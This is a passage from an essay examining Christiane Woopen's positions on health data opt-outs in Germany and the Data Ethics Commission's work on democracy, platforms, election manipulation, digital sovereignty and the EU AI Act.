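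Member states can come closer to her model. Misek and colleagues note that member states may offer finer-grained opt-outs, which could, for example, let a patient refuse commercial studies and allow the rest. Anna could then express most of her preferences, but she would have to know about the system and act first.

### Germany's electronic patient record

Germany had meanwhile made a similar change. Until 2025, people with public health insurance had to agree to each step in the creation and use of an electronic patient record. Stiftung Münch's *Opt-out bei der Patientenakte* (2022) announced a legal opinion on how to replace this requirement with an opt-out, and parliament passed two laws to do so at the end of 2023. The data protection commissioner, BfDI, noted that the bill on health data would also make research use of the records automatic unless patients opted out, instead of requiring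 their consent.

The switch came on 15 January 2025. By late February, insurers had set up records for 70 million of the roughly 74 million people with public insurance, according to Junge Welt's *Ärzte fordern mehr Zeit für E-Akte* (2025). This share of about 95 per cent shows how powerful a default is, but it doesn't measure how many people wanted a record or had heard of it.

Patients can object to the use of their record for research and still keep it for treatment, according to Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI. They can also block particular medical practices from accessing the record or hide single documents. These choices are useful, but a blanket objection to research is much cruder than the field-by-field preferences Woopen had in mind.

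A further bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für Daten und digitale Innovation im Gesundheitswesen*, is meant to implement the European regulation. The government plans an objection procedure, a register of people's choices that should start in 2029, and a research number for each person that lets offices link data and apply objections. In October 2026 the bill was before the Bundestag, where professional associations supported digitalisation but wanted it to work in practice (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesundheitsfachleute fordern praxistaugliche Digitalisierung*, 2026).

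The same bill revises the rules under which health insurers search data for signs that a member may fall seriously ill. n-tv's *Hausärzte sehen "Dammbruch" in geplantem Digitalgesetz* (2026) reports that the association of family doctors feared insurers could see patients' most intimate data, and spoke of a dam bursting. Woopen's greatest fear was that insurers would use data to charge sick members more, which public insurers in Germany could not do because they base contributions on income. But she had also said that people share data only if they can rely on nobody using them for unrelated purposes. A patient who worries about what an insurer might read can object to the whole record, and researchers would then lose those data too.

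## Democracy, the public sphere and a European way

Woopen wants technology policy to protect society as a whole, as well as individual patients through rules on health data. Speaking to the press in October 2019, she likened the Data Ethics Commission's opinion to the plan for a bridge resting on European values and described a future in which "society is held together by liberal and democratic principles", as the University of Cologne reports. She was therefore suggesting that Europe can use its own values to keep digital life democratic, which goes beyond saying that people have rights.

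### What Woopen fears for democracy

Woopen does not discuss disinformation or the power of platforms at any length in any interview or recorded talk found so far. Her closest remark is in the 2021 interview with Bundesdruckerei. The interviewer asked why people demand strict safeguards for medical research when they hand personal data to big technology companies every day. Woopen agreed that this is a contradiction. She said that social media let people get in touch quickly, join discussions easily and find things out at first hand. In her view, many users probably feel uneasy but put their concerns aside because they notice the benefits so directly. If she is right, warnings will not change much, because any harm to public debate builds slowly and affects everyone.

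The University of Bonn also lists her as the moderator of a public discussion on truth and science, though moderators mostly ask questions rather than present their own views.

The texts she signed with others are more explicit. In its 2018 statement on AI, the EGE under Woopen said that key decisions about the technology should come out of democratic debate. It also warned against digital tools that interfere with political decisions or free expression. At the Berlin panel a few months later, Woopen drew on Hannah Arendt for a similar view, that such choices belong to everyone. To make them together, people need somewhere to argue, and much of that argument now happens on platforms that a few companies own.

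The Datenethikkommission called digital technologies *systemrelevant* for democracy, a word Germans know from the 2008 bank rescues, where it meant too important to fail. Its members thought these technologies enabled new forms of political participation but could also bring manipulation and radicalisation. They also worried, under the heading of justice, about the massive build-up of power through data and technology.

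The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies later treated the subject much more fully in *Democracy in the Digital Age*, but this is not Woopen's work. The group finished it in June 2023 under another chair, Barbara Prainsack.

### Manipulating elections

The Data Ethics Commission's first recommendation was to act against ethically indefensible uses of data. These included influencing elections in ways that conflict with the principle of democracy, as well as total surveillance, addictive design and the deliberate exploitation of people's weaknesses.

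Every party tries to influence elections, and the members do not say in their summary where acceptable influence ends. The other items on the list suggest that it ends where a party exploits people's weaknesses, for example by using profiles to find anxious voters and then frightening them with an invented crime wave. Its opponents may also never get to answer the claim, because only the targets see it. A party that shows nurses its plans for hospital pay is also using data to target voters, but it does so to find people who may care about an argument.

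The second campaign is wrong even if it changes no votes, which matters because researchers have struggled to show that such targeting works. Many doubt that Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, influenced many voters. The scandal broke in March 2018, four months before the German government set up the Commission.

The members wrote that data protection law, civil law and the law on unfair competition already offered many tools, but that authorities used them too little, especially against companies with market power. They wanted the authorities to have far more staff and money.

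Since October 2025, an EU regulation on political advertising has required clear labels and explicit consent before advertisers use someone's data to target political messages online. It also forbids profiling with sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Their withdrawal removes honest advertisements along with manipulative ones, and it may hurt new parties most, since they have fewer other ways to reach voters.

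### Platforms as gatekeepers

The Commission also dealt with the software that selects and ranks posts, since most of what people see on a platform is not advertising. It worried most about the few "media intermediaries", such as large social networks and search engines, that act as gatekeepers to public debate. It was willing to consider measures as strong as a licensing procedure for them. The members held that the constitution obliges German lawmakers to protect the free formation of opinion. They wanted gatekeepers to offer users a balanced selection of posts that reflects the range of opinion, at least as an extra option.

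For other services, they suggested that the government consider labels for social bots (accounts run by software), more openness about how services rank news, and a right of reply in users' timelines. They also wanted journalists and researchers to have access to information about some systems that do not affect them personally.

The idea of a balanced selection resembles German broadcasting law. The Federal Constitutional Court has long required lawmakers to organise radio and television so that programmes carry the full range of opinion. But a broadcaster has a limited schedule and editors who answer for it, whereas a social network carries millions of posts a day. If a state authority decides which posts make a balanced selection, the government gains influence over opinions it should leave free, but if the company decides, it keeps its power as gatekeeper. The members' summary does not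 resolve this problem.

EU lawmakers avoided the problem in the Digital Services Act of 2022. Very large platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, and give approved researchers access to data. A platform can meet the first duty with a chronological feed, but such a feed favours whoever posts most often, so it isn't balanced. It is also optional, and people tend to stay with a default, as they did with Germany's electronic patient record.

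Two American experiments suggest how much changing a social media feed can affect political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reranked some X users' feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign to show fewer posts hostile to political opponents. Those users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a hundred-point scale.

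The effect is small, and neither experiment could show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. Still, the results support changing how the main feed ranks hostile posts better than they support adding a second feed. Changing the ranking is also more intrusive, because somebody has to decide what counts as hostile.

*European Public Sphere. Towards Digital Sovereignty for Europe*, from a project group at acatech, the German academy of engineering, proposes building an alternative European digital ecosystem that is accountable to citizens and has openness and privacy built into its technical design. On this view, a democracy needs some control over the infrastructure its citizens use for public debate, as well as rules for the companies that run it.

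### Digital sovereignty as an ethical duty

The Data Ethics Commission devoted the last chapter of its opinion to the "European way" it called for. It wanted European technologies to stand out for their consistent alignment with European values and fundamental rights. It named the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights as the documents where these are mainly set out. It gave the state particular responsibility for setting and enforcing ethical standards in the digital world.

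The members based their case for digital sovereignty on this responsibility. A state can keep its promise to protect citizens only if it is politically and economically strong. If it depends too much on others, it turns from a "rule maker" into a "rule taker", and its citizens must live with terms set by foreign powers or by companies that largely escape democratic control. The members concluded that working for digital sovereignty expresses ethical responsibility as well as political foresight. DataEthics.eu's *German Commission*, an English summary of the opinion, made this conclusion its headline.

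An incident at the International Criminal Court in The Hague illustrates what the members had in mind. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the American government imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source package from Germany. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended that public authorities use more open-source software, though its reason was transparency.

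But a state can make rules for technology it does not own. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the American platform X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act. Companies that want European customers have a reason to obey European rules, wherever their servers are. Dependence is most dangerous when Europeans could not manage without a service, and the service's owner or the owner's government knows this. The Commission's argument is therefore strong for the software that courts and hospitals run on, but much weaker as a reason to build a European version of everything.

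Politicians often use the term "digital sovereignty" more loosely. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* notes that chancellors and presidents, security agencies, internet activists and business associations all call for it. They can agree so easily partly because they may mean different things. The Data Ethics Commission was mainly concerned with democratic states' power to set rules, whereas the "data sovereignty" that Woopen adopted for health care concerns a patient's control over her own data. A state could have extensive power to set rules and still deny its citizens control over their data.

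Europe has not reached the goal in either case. A Bundesbank paper (2026) was still about finding measures that Germany and Europe could adopt quickly to strengthen digital sovereignty, and "a real counterweight to the current market conditions".

### The contrast with the United States and China

The Data Ethics Commission wrote that Europe faces other value systems and models of society in the global race for technology, but it named no country. Woopen herself criticised China's social scoring in 2018. No similar remark by her about the United States is known, and her example of Google's telephone assistant concerned deception, not American policy. The familiar contrast between European, Chinese and American models comes from the wider debate.

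Anu Bradford, a law professor in New York, distinguishes three approaches to technology in her book *Digital Empires*, which she discussed in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023). Americans leave technology largely to companies and markets, the Chinese government uses it to strengthen the state, and the EU begins with the rights of citizens. The foreword to *Smarte Resilienz*, a German study, says many hope that with this "third way" Europe would give the common good more weight than the United States does and allow individuals much more freedom than China does.

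The European way differs from the Chinese one less in the rights it gives users than in the limits it places on the state. Platforms in the United States are mostly free to rank posts as they like, while EU law requires large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. China has also required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations since March 2022. But the same Chinese regulation requires companies to uphold "mainstream" values, and a user who thinks the authorities have abused it cannot turn to an independent court.

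This is awkward for a programme that relies heavily on the state. European authorities do not always welcome such limits. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan private messages for images of child abuse. Many data protection experts saw this as mass surveillance. The aim was good, and the dispute shows that Europeans can appeal to European values and still disagree about what those values permit.

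### Does Europe regulate while others build?

Critics of the European way usually complain that Europe writes rules for technology that others make. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. In Table.Media's *Feiyu Xu* (2024), Xu, a German AI entrepreneur, said that Germans were too modest and had not been aggressive enough. After J. D. Vance's 2025 Munich speech shocked many Europeans, she told German-UDS that Europe should draw up a strategic plan for its own success before working out how to deal with the United States or China. Even Bradford, whose book calls the EU an empire, had to discuss on the podcast Europe Inside Out whether Europe might become an American or Chinese colony. She found the question provocative but said Europeans had to ask it because of their dependencies.

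Woopen had answered the complaint in the 2021 interview. She said the Data Ethics Commission did not want to hinder innovation or create a "bureaucratic monster". In her view, rules should be clever enough to be easy to apply, and they should provide security so that innovation can be "all the more powerful and effective". She gave no evidence that security helps innovation, but the idea is plausible. A hospital, for instance, will buy diagnostic software more readily if it knows who pays for a mistake.

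The Commission was more cautious in its own text. Its members, who included the president of the Federation of German Industries, warned that overly rigid and detailed laws could burden German innovators so much that they fell behind the rest of the world.

Experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation of 2018, supports the warning. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after it took effect and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of these apps presumably depended on data they should never have collected, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

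Regulation is much harder to blame for the shortage of European AI models. The EU's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, and most of its duties did not yet apply that year. Fear of the coming rules may have put off some investors, but Europe was already behind. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, points instead to Europe's fragmented market, its shortage of risk capital, its harsh treatment of bankrupt founders and its trouble attracting foreign talent. If she is right, Europe could drop many of its rules and still not catch up. Her explanation is a better answer to the complaint than Woopen's, but it doesn't show that rules strengthen innovation. For that to happen, companies would at least need to know early what the rules require.

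### The Commission's influence and the AI Act

The Data Ethics Commission had recommended an EU regulation with general requirements for all algorithmic systems, graded by its five levels of criticality, and more detailed rules for particular sectors. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which also sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Wendehorst claimed in January 2024 that EU law had built on the Data Ethics Commission's work.

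Woopen is hardly neutral as former co-spokesperson of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, but other evidence supports her. The European Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020 cited the German proposal for five levels. EU policymakers also knew the German opinion first-hand. Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department, was one of the Data Ethics Commission's sixteen members. Roberto Viola, who led the department that later drafted the AI Act, was due to discuss the opinion with Woopen and Wendehorst at its launch. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, considers Germany perhaps the most important force in shaping the EU's approach to digital regulation.

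None of this proves that the AI Act would have looked different without the Data Ethics Commission. Ursula von der Leyen promised a European law on AI in July 2019, three months before the commission's opinion appeared, and lawmakers had long graded product safety rules by risk.

The Act also falls short of the proposal. It covers only AI, so a bank that scores customers with a simple points formula may not be covered. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by listing products and uses, whereas the Data Ethics Commission wanted a general test of potential harm. The Commission's members thought official approval might be justified from level 3 upwards, but the Act allows most providers of high-risk systems to check their own compliance.

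The Data Ethics Commission and the AI Act differ in principle on elections. The Commission regarded undemocratic influence on elections as indefensible. The Act classes systems designed to influence how people vote as high-risk, but permits them unless they fall under a general prohibition, such as the one on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and influencing elections, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The same amendment bans "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, from December 2026.

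One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Postponement spares companies from guessing how to comply, but it penalises those that prepared in time and leaves citizens without the protection for longer. Woopen had said that good rules give people security and are easy to apply, and the EU has not yet achieved either for high-risk AI.
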